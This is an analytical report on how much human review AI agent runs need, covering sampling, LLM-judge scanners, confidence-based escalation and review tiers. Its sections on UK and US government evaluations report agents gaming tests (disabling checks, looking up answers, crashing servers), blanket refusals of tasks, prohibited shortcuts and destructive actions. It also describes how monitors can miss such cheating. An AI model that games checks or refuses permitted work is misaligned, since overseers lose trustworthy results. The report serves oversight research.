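If two reviewers each catch a fraction $s$ of failures and make their mistakes independently, together they catch $1-(1-s)^2$, or 75% when each catches half. The sample needed to find a failure that occurs in 1% of runs then falls from 598 runs to 398, but reading each run twice raises the work from 299 hours to 398. A team that only wants to know whether a type of failure exists does better to have the second reviewer read different runs.

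A second reviewer is more useful when the verdict on a particular run matters. Before a large payment goes out, halving the chance of missing a problem may well be worth the second reviewer's wage, and reading a different run instead would not reduce that risk. Second readings also expose false alarms.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is $\rho$, the chance that both miss a failure is

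$$(1-s)^2 + \rho\,s(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the pair catches 62.5% of failures, so the second reviewer adds half the expected gain. With $\rho = 1$, the second reviewer adds nothing.

The correlation between reviewers' errors can plausibly be 1. Suppose half of the failures are obvious, such as a refund to a stranger's card, and the other half are omissions that leave no step in the log. If every reviewer catches all the obvious failures and none of the omissions, each has a sensitivity of 50%, and adding reviewers doesn't raise it. A larger sample wouldn't help with the omissions either, because reviewers would miss them in every run.

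Giving reviewers the same summaries or drafts, as in *LongRCA Bench* and *Failure as a Process*, probably also raises the correlation between their judgments, though neither study measured by how much. The money is probably better spent on a rubric from a different team, or a reviewer from a different background, than on a second reviewer with the same training.

### Experts and waiting time

Finding one failure by random reading costs about $hw/(ps)$, where $h$ is the hours needed to review a run, $w$ is the reviewer's hourly pay, $p$ is the failure rate and $s$ is the share of failures the reviewer catches. At half an hour per run and a 1% failure rate, an annotator paid $20 an hour who catches half of the failures finds one for every $2,000 spent. An expert paid $150 an hour who catches 90% finds one for every $8,333. The annotator remains cheaper unless they catch fewer than 12% of failures.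 In earlier experiments, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, a 3.4-fold difference in skill compared with the 7.5-fold difference in pay here.

This comparison is misleading for failures that take expertise to recognise. An annotator without medical training may catch every booking at the wrong clinic but never notice a missing heart test. For the missing test, $s$ is zero and the cost per failure found is infinite, however low the wage. A sensible division gives cheaper reviewers the checks that a written policy can settle and leaves the rest to experts.

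Some expertise is hard to buy at any price. The three *Counsel* annotators each had more than ten years' experience of data science and language processing, and together they covered only 225 runs. The 5,000 hours for OSWorld-Pro came from 25 annotators and reviewers, an average of five full-time weeks each. An airline or hospital that uses its own senior staff as reviewers takes them away from passengers or patients, a loss greater than their hourly pay.

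Review before action delays the action, mostly because cases wait in a queue. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of ten minutes per case, or six cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to verdict as $1/(6-\lambda)$ hours, where $\lambda$ is the number of arrivals per hour. That is 20 minutes with three arrivals an hour, one hour with five, and two hours with five and a half. To keep the average at 20 minutes, the company has to pay a reviewer who is idle half the time.

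Agents also work at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time people before holidays and sickness. If the reviewer works office hours instead, an agent that asks for approval at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, and the flight it was trying to book could be full by then. A kettle shop customer waiting in a chat window would probably give up much sooner. An overnight wait matters much less for a supplier payment due at the end of the month.

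### Longer runs

Agent runs are getting longer, at least for software work. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR had to build longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

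Everyday work may not be changing as fast. The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Simple customer service may hardly change, since refunding a kettle takes about seven steps however capable the agent is.

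A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, so it doesn't directly show how long the log will be or how long it will take to review. SWE-bench allows a rough conversion. *Counsel* estimates that a typical task takes an experienced engineer about an hour, and TRAIL's annotators took 40 minutes to label one run, or two hours with verification. Checking every step therefore took about as much human time as doing the task. At the same ratio, a 27-hour task would need 18 hours of labelling, or 54 with verification, which would cancel most or all of the labour the agent saved.

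Review time probably grows more slowly than log length, judging by how little time the extra steps in TRAIL added. But reviewers may be saving that time by reading less of each long log, which would make them miss a larger share of the errors.

A team that reads only a sample of runs may not need to read more steps to find a serious error when runs are longer. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, independently of the others. About 1% of ten-step runs then contain an error, and a perfect reviewer needs to read 300 runs, or 3,000 steps, for a 95% chance of finding an error. With 100-step runs, about 9.5% contain an error, and the reviewer needs to read 30 runs, which is again 3,000 steps.

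The calculation assumes that reviewers catch errors at step 90 as reliably as at step 9, which is doubtful. An error in a long run may depend on an instruction from 80 steps earlier, and readers of the long runs in *LongRCA Bench* often disagreed widely about where a failure began. If sensitivity fell by half on the 100-step runs, the team would have to read about 6,000 steps for the same chance of finding an error.

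## Choosing which trajectories people read

When a team can't read every run, the way it chooses runs limits what it can find. The sample sizes calculated earlier are for runs picked at random. Most teams would rather have people read the runs that look suspicious. Reviewers then find more failures per hour, but the team can't tell from those runs alone how many failures it missed.

### Four ways to divide the work

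Suppose the kettle shop's agent handles 10,000 runs a month, 100 of which contain a serious failure, and the reviewers have time for 500.

If the reviewers pick the 500 at random, they will find about five failures. That is few, but they don't need to know in advance what a failure looks like, so a reader might notice that the agent never asks customers for confirmation. Because every run had the same chance of selection, the reviewers can also use those failures to estimate how many occurred in the whole month.

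Risk-based sampling picks runs by features the team already associates with harm. If the month's 500 largest refunds contain 30 of its 100 failures, reading them finds six times as many failures as reading 500 runs at random. It would still miss the other 70, including the £38 kettle refund. For tests of agents, Dubois and colleagues suggest less obvious features, such as success in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. They also suggest looking at runs that nearly hit a step limit and at agents that solved hard tasks after failing easy ones. Finally, they recommend reading more than a proportional share of rare but critical cases, such as mental health crises in a chatbot's conversations.

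An automated scanner can cover all 10,000 runs and flag some for people to read, but it finds only what somebody thought to describe. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few and missed others, because models refuse in many ways. An LLM judge handles varied wording better.

The agent can also report its confidence in its own result, and the team can escalate the runs with low confidence. This costs almost nothing and finds cases that the agent rates as hard, but it misses mistakes made with high confidence. For example, an agent that overlooks the confirmation rule can still report high confidence in a refund for the right amount to the right card.

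### The UK institute's 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review that combined several of these methods. Agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the challenges. They noticed that some models refused the task and others gave up after trying for a while, then counted how often this happened.

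Transcript length alone exposed the most serious problem. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which UK AISI calls B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the agent's messages were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. B4 had not engaged with the task in these attempts, so its pass rate understated what it might be able to do by an unknown amount.

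Keyword searches confirmed the refusals, but searching only for a standard apology would have understated the problem in another model, B5. The apology appeared in 10% of B5's transcripts, while a warning about the provider's usage policy appeared in 31%.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as a claim that the task was unsolvable. They had tried giving it whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. Scanning ten failed attempts from each model cost about £30 per statement, or 33p per transcript. At that price, checking the full set for one statement would cost about £2,100, though probably less in practice because failed attempts tend to be the longest.

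People checked the scanner by looking at some of the messages it had flagged and some it hadn't. UK AISI accepts that a statistical validation would have been better, and that its first reading needed a stricter protocol, including a sampling method that could put limits on how common each problem was. The first reading also covered only failed runs, which suited finding out why agents underperformed but could not reveal agents that passed by cheating. The researchers did check that no transcript was short enough to suggest a lucky guess or a broken grader.

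In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it now manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. It said that, to its knowledge, no model had cheated without being caught, but that assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating. CyberScoop reports that the institute combines manual review with LLM monitoring and warns that this may not always work.

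### The US centre's search for cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to the UK institute, had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scanner that gives each transcript to three LLM reviewers, along with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each reviewer rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case of cheating if the average is at least 5.

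Most of the human work took place while CAISI was developing the scanner. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team began with deliberately "overzealous" model reviewers, which flagged any internet search and any successful solution other than the expected one. Staff read the flagged cases and narrowed the rubric. They also studied cases on which the three models disagreed, since these often pointed to an unclear rule, and kept their own labels to test later versions of the scanner. Telling the models the intended solution reduced false alarms considerably, especially on hacking challenges, where designers hide the answer in many different places.

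Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, report how often cheating led to a successful result:

| Test | What the agent did | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that its code had to pass | 0.2% |
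| CVE-Bench (security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI reported three such cases by GPT-5 and one by o3 on Cybench. At a rate of 0.1%, people would have had to read about 3,000 randomly chosen logs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so the scanner was nearly indispensable for SWE-bench Verified. By contrast, a perfect reader would probably have found the CVE-Bench problem within about 60 randomly chosen logs.

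CAISI is right to call these figures lower bounds. The human checks it describes covered cases that the scanner had flagged or on which the three models disagreed. Such checks can remove false alarms, but if all three models mistook a new form of cheating for honest work, the case would not appear in the table.

How readily a scanner should flag trajectories depends on what the team wants from it. CAISI was looking for tricks it might not have imagined, so a false alarm only meant some extra reading. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* aimed to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use, so it took particular care to avoid false positives. Its LLM judge also marks whether a case was a "tough call" and whether it was "severe", for example because the agent took a destructive action that is hard to reverse. A team could use these marks to decide what people read first.

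A threshold that works for one LLM judge may not suit another. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models scored the severity of failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions on a scale from 1 to 10, across 2,904 coding trajectories. Some models scored consistently more harshly than others. If a company replaces its judge but still sends reviewers every run scored 5 or more, the number of runs they receive may rise or fall sharply even though the agent hasn't changed.

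### Correcting a scanner's rates

People who read only flagged runs can measure how many flags are false alarms, but not how many failures the scanner missed. Measuring missed failures requires reading a random sample of unflagged runs, which Dubois and colleagues also recommend.

Suppose an LLM judge reads all 10,000 of the kettle shop's runs and flags 800. Reviewers then read a random 200 of the flagged runs and a random 400 of the other 9,200.

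| | Runs | Read by people | Faulty among those read | Estimated faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 480 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 184 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | | 664 (6.6%) |

If $f$ is the share of runs that the judge flags, $q$ the share of flagged runs that are faulty and $m$ the share of unflagged runs that are faulty, the corrected rate is

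$$\hat{p} = f q + (1-f)\,m = 0.08 \times 0.60 + 0.92 \times 0.02 = 0.066$$

The judge's own figure of 8% was too high, but a team that read only the flagged runs would have reported 4.8%, which is too low. The sample also shows that the judge caught 480 of about 664 failures, or 72%. The clinical audit corrected its figures in a similar way, by weighting each run according to its chance of selection.

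The estimate of missed failures is rough, because eight faults in 400 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.9% to 3.9%, or between 80 and 360 missed failures in the month. This is usually the largest source of uncertainty in the result, since each fault found in the unflagged sample represents 23 runs, while each fault in the flagged sample represents only four. Extra reading is therefore often more useful on runs that the judge passed. The correction also assumes that the reviewers are right. If they noticed only half of the faults in the unflagged runs, the real number of misses would be about 370.

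The shop can't simply reuse the 60% and the 2% the next month, because both shares change when failures become more or less common. The judge's sensitivity $s$ (72%) and its false alarm rate on sound runs $b$ (320 of 9,336, or 3.4%) are more likely to stay stable. If the judge flags a share $f$ of the new runs, the failure rate is approximately

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f - b}{s - b}$$

With 12% of runs flagged, this gives 12.4%, while the old shares would give 9.0%. The formula fails if the agent starts making a new kind of mistake that the judge handles worse, so the shop still needs some fresh human labels each month.

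A judge may need hardly any correction for behaviour that is easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner against a researcher's labels on 400 samples, and it had an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused at all. They advise validating a scanner on every category it uses and on cases close to its threshold, and repeating the validation whenever the underlying model changes. They consider it an open question how many samples to label. They chose to label a quarter of their data, which would be far too much reading for most companies.

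### Estimating the judge's bias

A company that compares several agents needs to know whether its judge is equally strict with all of them. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for this, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues set out in full in *Skewed Score* (2025). People and the judge both grade some of the runs, and a single model estimates how good the agents are and how the two kinds of grader differ. The simplest version for pass or fail verdicts on two agents is

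$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H + \beta_2 B$$

where $P$ is the probability of a pass, $H$ is 1 if a person graded the run and 0 if the judge did, and $B$ is 1 for runs by agent B and 0 for runs by agent A. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is then the effect of using a human grader, and $\beta_2$ is the difference between the agents once the grader has been taken into account.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of agent A's runs and people pass 80%. The odds of a pass are 9 to 1 with the judge and 4 to 1 with people, so $\beta_1 = \ln(4/9) \approx -0.81$. If the judge passes 60% of agent B's runs (odds of 1.5 to 1), the model predicts that people will pass 40% (odds of about 0.67 to 1). Subtracting agent A's ten-point gap would instead give 50%.

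That prediction assumes that the judge is equally lenient towards both agents. To test this, people can also grade some of agent B's runs, and the analyst can add a term for the combination of human grader and agent B. UK AISI notes that some studies have found judges that favour longer answers or models from their own family, and the extra term would reveal the second bias. The framework uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. This helps when a team has only a few hundred human labels. The human coefficient still measures only how far the judge and the reviewers differ, not which of them is right.

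### READY and the agent's own confidence

Escalating on an agent's confidence requires a rule for how much confidence is enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to choose that rule and test it. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and its creators work mainly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They measure the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together:

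$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Here $c$ is the share of cases that the company accepts without review, $a$ is the success rate of those cases, and $a_h$ is the success rate of the cases that people review. Suppose the company accepts 70% of cases, 80% of them are right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right. Then $R = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.83$. If the reviewers get only 60% right, $R$ falls to 0.74, even though the agent, the threshold and the review hours are the same.

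The company can raise $c$ by lowering the confidence an agent needs for automatic acceptance, but $a$ then usually falls. If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule that meets a target sends the fewest cases to people. A confidence threshold can work even if the agent's figures are inaccurate. An agent that reports 95% when it is right 80% of the time is still useful if its wrong answers tend to have lower figures than its right ones.

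Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 750 hospital cases from the benchmark described in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In each case, an agent searches a real patient's anonymised records to answer an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, that data are missing, or that the case is medically ambiguous, and gives its confidence as a percentage. A group of AI models wrote the reference answers, which the researchers calibrated against clinicians' blinded reviews of a subset. In the results below, "right" therefore means matching labels that came mostly from models.

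On 375 development cases, the researchers looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of five points. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit of $R$ on these held-out cases reached the target. The margin allows for the fact that a threshold tuned to one set of cases performs better on that set than on new ones. Over a range of targets, 95% of the rules qualified with the margin and 46% without it.

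At a target of 76%, the results for six of the 16 systems show that the agents' own scores are a poor guide to the review those agents need.

| System | Right without review (development cases) | Sent to people | Estimated $R$ | Lower limit of $R$ | Break-even $a_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
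| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where 50% is no better than chance. The researchers picked this pair for its similar accuracy and different quality of confidence, so the gap shows what can happen and isn't typical of any two agents.

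GLM-5.2 shows why the held-out test matters. Its threshold seemed to need very little review, and its estimated reliability on new cases was just above the target, but the lower limit of that estimate was well below it. Better reviewers would not have fixed this, because even perfect ones could have affected only the 10.9% of cases they saw. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold that let it handle some cases alone met the requirement, so people would have had to review everything.

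### The assumed reviewer

READY's weakest point is $a_h$, the accuracy of people on escalated cases. Nobody reviewed the cases that the agents would have escalated. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, and they state that every result depends on this assumption. It also meant that no rule in the study could have reached a reliability above 90%, however good the agent was.

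They offer two ways to judge how much the assumption matters. One is to repeat the analysis with other values. Averaged over all systems and targets, people would have to review 39% of cases if they were always right, 53% if they were right 90% of the time, and 76% if they were right 80% of the time. Less accurate reviewers therefore have to review more cases, which is a problem for a company whose reviewers are already tired.

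The other is the break-even value, the lowest $a_h$ at which the chosen rule still qualifies. It is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 leaves much less room for reviewer error. A company can compare these values with tests of its own reviewers, which is more useful than debating whether 90% is realistic.

Break-even values are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the escalated cases are. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the held-out cases as on the development ones, it was already right in about 46% of the cases it would have escalated. Reviewers would then have to correct about 40% of its mistakes to reach the break-even accuracy of 67.7%, and about 82% to reach the assumed 90%, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 escalated easier cases and was right in about 64% of them, so its reviewers would have to correct about 45% of its mistakes to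 break even and 72% to reach 90%. By this rough estimate, reviewers need about the same skill to break even with either agent, and the 90% assumption is more generous to Sonnet 5. Many people in the experiments described earlier caught half of the errors or fewer. Such reviewers might just reach the break-even values but would fall far short of 90%.

### What confidence lets through

Good reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see. The figures for Sonnet 5 imply that it got about 84% of its 264 accepted cases right, leaving roughly 43 wrong answers that nobody would have read. At the assumed rate, the 111 reviewed cases would have added only 11 more. About four-fifths of the remaining errors would therefore have been in the cases where the agent was most confident.

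The 16 systems' stated confidence was especially misleading on the hardest judgements. When they answered yes, they were right 86% of the time and their average confidence was 89%. When they concluded that a case was medically ambiguous, they were right 34% of the time, but their average confidence was still 80%.

These figures also use outcome grading, which counts a case as a success if the final answer was right. Chatrath and colleagues separately recorded whether an agent had taken a prohibited shortcut in its investigation, and found that accuracy dropped by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when such runs no longer counted as successes. They then repeated the READY analysis with this stricter definition. The average share of cases that people had to review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, so a company that cares how its agent reached an answer will need considerably more review than the headline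 results suggest. At the 76% target, two of Google's Gemini Flash models went from about 38% review to 100%. Sonnet 5 rose from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4 from 39.2% to 46.9%, so the gap between them shrank from about ten points to five.

READY's experiment also covers only finished runs. A reviewer who corrects an agent partway through changes the rest of the run, so a company would have to test that kind of review by running the agent with reviewers in place. The result holds only for the agent, tools and mix of cases in the test. A new model or a different kind of patient could lower $a$ without any visible sign, because the agent may stay just as confident.

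A company that accepts runs based on confidence therefore needs to review a random sample of them, for the same reason that it needs to review a random sample of the runs a scanner passed. Reading 100 accepted runs would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points around an 84% success rate, which is enough to detect a sharp drop but not a slow decline. To measure $a_h$, the company could have a specialist redo some of the escalated cases without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

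## Which risk levels justify full human review

The READY method finds the cheapest way to reach a target reliability, but a company still has to choose the target, which tasks need people to read every run, and whether they must finish before the agent acts. The company can make many of these decisions by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents, though this comparison is least reliable for rare, very damaging errors.

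### The break-even rule

Let $p$ be the chance that a run contains a serious error, $L$ the loss that such an error causes, and $s$ the reviewer's sensitivity. Without review, the average loss is $pL$ per run. A reviewer who catches errors in time to prevent the loss lowers it to $p(1-s)L$. The difference is $psL$, so a review that costs $c$ pays for itself when

$$p\,s\,L > c \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad L > \frac{c}{p\,s}$$

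Take a review that costs $200, which buys about 80 minutes of an expert paid $150 an hour. If 2% of runs contain a serious error and the expert catches 60% of them, the loss per error has to exceed 200/(0.02 × 0.6), or about $16,700. Other values give very different thresholds for the same $200 review:

| Runs with a serious error | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 14% |
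|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,200 | $3,300 | $14,300 |
| 2% | $11,100 | $16,700 | $71,400 |
| 0.1% | $222,000 | $333,000 | $1.4 million |

The last column is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment.

Reading every kettle refund clearly fails the test. A ten-minute read costs the shop £2.50 and saves 19p on average if 1% of runs contain an error, reviewers catch half of them, and each error loses the full £38. Reading a sample can still be worth the money, because developers who learn of a fault can remove it from every later run. Reading 598 runs costs about £1,500 and gives a 95% chance of catching at least one such error. If the developers then fix the cause, the shop saves about £3,800 a month on 10,000 runs. The rule leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues reading runs after they finish.

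The calculation also leaves out some costs, such as mistaken blocks. If the expert wrongly blocks 5% of sound runs and each mistaken block costs $500, the $200 review effectively costs about $224, and the threshold rises from $16,700 to $18,700. Running an automatic check first raises the threshold much more. If a few lines of code stop 90% of the errors, $p$ falls to 0.2% for the runs that reach the expert, and the threshold rises to about $167,000.

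### Where the rule fails

An unknown error rate is less of a problem when errors are fairly common, because the rule needs only the product $ps$, the share of reviews that turn up a serious error. A team that found serious errors in 12 of its last 1,000 reviews can use 1.2% for $ps$.

For rare errors, the product $ps$ is almost impossible to estimate. After $n$ reviews without a find, a team can be 95% confident only that $ps$ is below about $3/n$. To show that review isn't worth its cost, the team needs $3/n < c/L$, or $n > 3L/c$, and that many reviews would cost more than $3L$. For a $10 million error and reviews at $200 each, this means 150,000 clean reviews, costing $30 million. No company will do this, so for rare and very expensive errors the decision depends on judging how often they might plausibly happen.

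An attacker can also change the rate suddenly. Instructions hidden in a web page may raise $p$ from nearly zero to nearly one in runs where the agent reads the page.

**Some losses, such as a wrongful arrest or a death, have no agreed dollar value**, so they can't simply go into the formula as $L$. Even when money is a fair measure, an average may hide the outcome a company fears. Suppose one task has a 2% chance of losing $20,000 and another has a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing $20 million. Both lose $400 per run on average, so the break-even rule treats them alike, but the second could bankrupt a small firm.

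Chatrath and colleagues allow for this in READY with an optional second condition, which lets a company limit its worst losses as well as set a reliability target. One measure they suggest is Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. In the worst 1% of runs, the first task loses an average of $20,000 and the second $40,000. In the worst 5%, both lose an average of $8,000, so the measure distinguishes the tasks only if it covers a small enough share of the worst runs. Calculating it also requires an estimate of the 1 in 50,000 chance, which a test on a few hundred cases can't provide.

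**The company that decides whether to review may not bear most of the loss from an error.** If a bank's agent wrongly rejects a mortgage application, the bank loses the profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose the house. Suppose a review costs the bank $50 and prevents a wrongful rejection in one case in 100, and each wrongful rejection loses the bank $2,000 in profit. The review then saves the bank $20 on average, so the bank will skip it. If the applicant's loss is $30,000, the same review prevents an average of $320 in combined losses. This is the strongest economic argument for a legal duty to review, because the company's own calculation would not lead it to do so.

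**The reviewer may find the error too late.** If review can prevent only a share $v$ of the loss, the condition becomes $psvL > c$. When the review happens before a payment goes out, $v$ is 1. If it happens afterwards and the bank can recover 30% of the money, $v$ is 0.3 and the $16,700 threshold rises to about $55,600. If someone reads the log the day after a leak of medical records, $v$ is close to zero.

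### Features that set the tier

Each feature that should decide how much review a task gets changes a term in the rule. Severity sets $L$, and reversibility sets $v$. If a machine can check the result, fewer errors reach the reviewer. High volume makes full review expensive and tires the reviewers, which lowers $s$. The cost of a review includes the wait, so it is higher for urgent tasks. An agent that disconnects a server during an attack can't wait 20 minutes for approval, so it is safer to limit it to actions that an engineer can easily undo. If no expert is available, the choice may be between a reviewer with a low $s$ and leaving the task to people.

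Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, gives a similar list in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which separates factors that affect the severity of a failure from factors that affect its likelihood. The severity factors include how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether the changes are reversible. The likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted content. The framework also warns that a company sees less of what an agent does when an outside supplier runs it.

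The framework describes how the company Dayos turned such factors into tiers for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The user confirms the agent's proposal; a reviewer audits a selection of runs every two weeks |
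| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between systems | An engineer approves the fix before the agent applies it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | People do the work |

The scheme is sensible, but Dayos overestimates how reversible some actions in its lowest tier are. It treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that doesn't undo the consequences if the person has already read the files. The two weeks between audits leave plenty of time for this to happen.

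Risk tiers work better for individual actions than for whole agents. Tencent's coding assistant, another case in IMDA's framework, can read files without approval but needs approval to change them, which lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent, but the software asks again if a later command that fits the approved pattern looks suspicious. Similarly, the kettle agent could look up orders without approval but need it for large refunds. With a $1,000 limit on single payments, an agent could still make ten payments of $900, so the software should also track the total for each customer or supplier.

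### Irreversible actions in the middle of a run

An agent may take an irreversible action long before its run ends, and approval of the final result comes too late to stop it. This happened in a run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, but it gave its own account that name, messaged the wrong person and waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer who saw the rename request next to the original task would probably have refused it within a minute. By the end of the run, a reviewer would have found a failed task and an account that still had the wrong name.

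One study of 95 failed runs suggests that a reviewer who stops a run halfway would often have enough evidence to judge it. The median error occurred 18% of the way into the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Claude annotated the runs, and most were question-answering tasks with little chance to do damage, so the percentages may differ for agents that move money.

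Software can sometimes return an agent to an earlier saved state, but this is a poor substitute for review. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment that has already gone through.

An approval should cover one exact action, because agents write each request from scratch and a second attempt may differ from the first. If a reviewer approves a £900 payment and the connection fails, the software should resend the approved request under the same reference number, so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. If the agent writes a new request instead, the reviewer will not have seen it. The software should also refuse the action if no reviewer responds, as IMDA recommends when the approval system fails.

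Reviewers can compare runs after they finish and find a fault in the agent that no single approval would reveal. In a Singapore government trial with Google, testers checked whether an agent that filled in applications for social assistance left out irrelevant personal details. The agent often included them. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes thought the details were relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. These two mistakes need different corrections, and the testers could not have distinguished them from the completed form alone.

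Reading finished runs also supports accountability. A customer who lost money, or a court, may want to know what the agent did and who approved it. IMDA advises companies to keep failure logs that nobody can delete. The same logs let a second person check whether the approvers were paying attention.

### Four tiers of review

The four tiers below are this report's own synthesis of the evidence on cost, sensitivity and reversibility, and do not come from any law or standard. The boundaries between them are matters of judgement.

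| Tier | Suitable tasks | What people read | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated checks and a small random sample | Small, reversible losses; a machine can check most results; high volume | A random sample of finished runs | Software operations: an agent repairs failing tests in a separate copy of the code |
| 2. Escalation | Moderate losses; warning signs identify many of the errors | Every run that a rule or scanner flags, before payment where possible, and a random sample of the rest | Finance: an agent matches suppliers' invoices with orders and schedules payment for the end of the month |
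| 3. Full expert review before action | Severe or irreversible losses; the result alone doesn't show whether the route was safe; volume low enough for experts | The full log up to the proposed action, every time | Medicine: an agent prepares a heart patient's discharge plan and prescriptions |
| 4. Human review as one of several safeguards | Losses so large that the errors reviewers miss would still be unacceptable | The full log, by at least two people working separately, along with independent evidence | Public decisions: an agent searches camera footage for a suspect and proposes an arrest |

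In the invoice example, escalation can pay when full review doesn't, because the runs people review have a higher error probability $p$. Suppose 0.5% of invoices involve a serious error, the average loss is $2,000, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors costs $10 per run. Reviewing every run prevents an average of $6 in losses per run, less than the $10 cost. If the agent escalates invoices with new bank details or amounts that don't match the order, and 30% of those contain an error, each review prevents an average of $360 in losses.

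For the discharge plan, the clinical audit of 300 cases gives a rough value for $p$. Among the hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis, 11.3% showed severe potential harm. Suppose nurses and other doctors would have stopped nine out of ten of those errors anyway, which leaves 1.13%. A specialist who spends half an hour on each run at $150 an hour costs $75. If the specialist catches 40% of the remaining errors, review is worth its cost when an error costs more than about $16,600, and a serious heart complication surely does. If the specialist catches only 10%, the threshold is about $66,000, which is probably still low enough. The specialist has to read the steps because unsafe decisions often came before correct diagnoses.

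The highest tier exists because a review can pass the break-even rule even when the agent is not safe to use. If an agent makes an error in 2% of runs, each error loses $10 million, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors, a $200 review prevents $120,000 of expected loss per run. The errors the reviewer misses still cost an expected $80,000 per run. A second reviewer reduces this to $32,000 if their mistakes are independent, and to $56,000 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Adding more reviewers won't bring the loss down to an acceptable level, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

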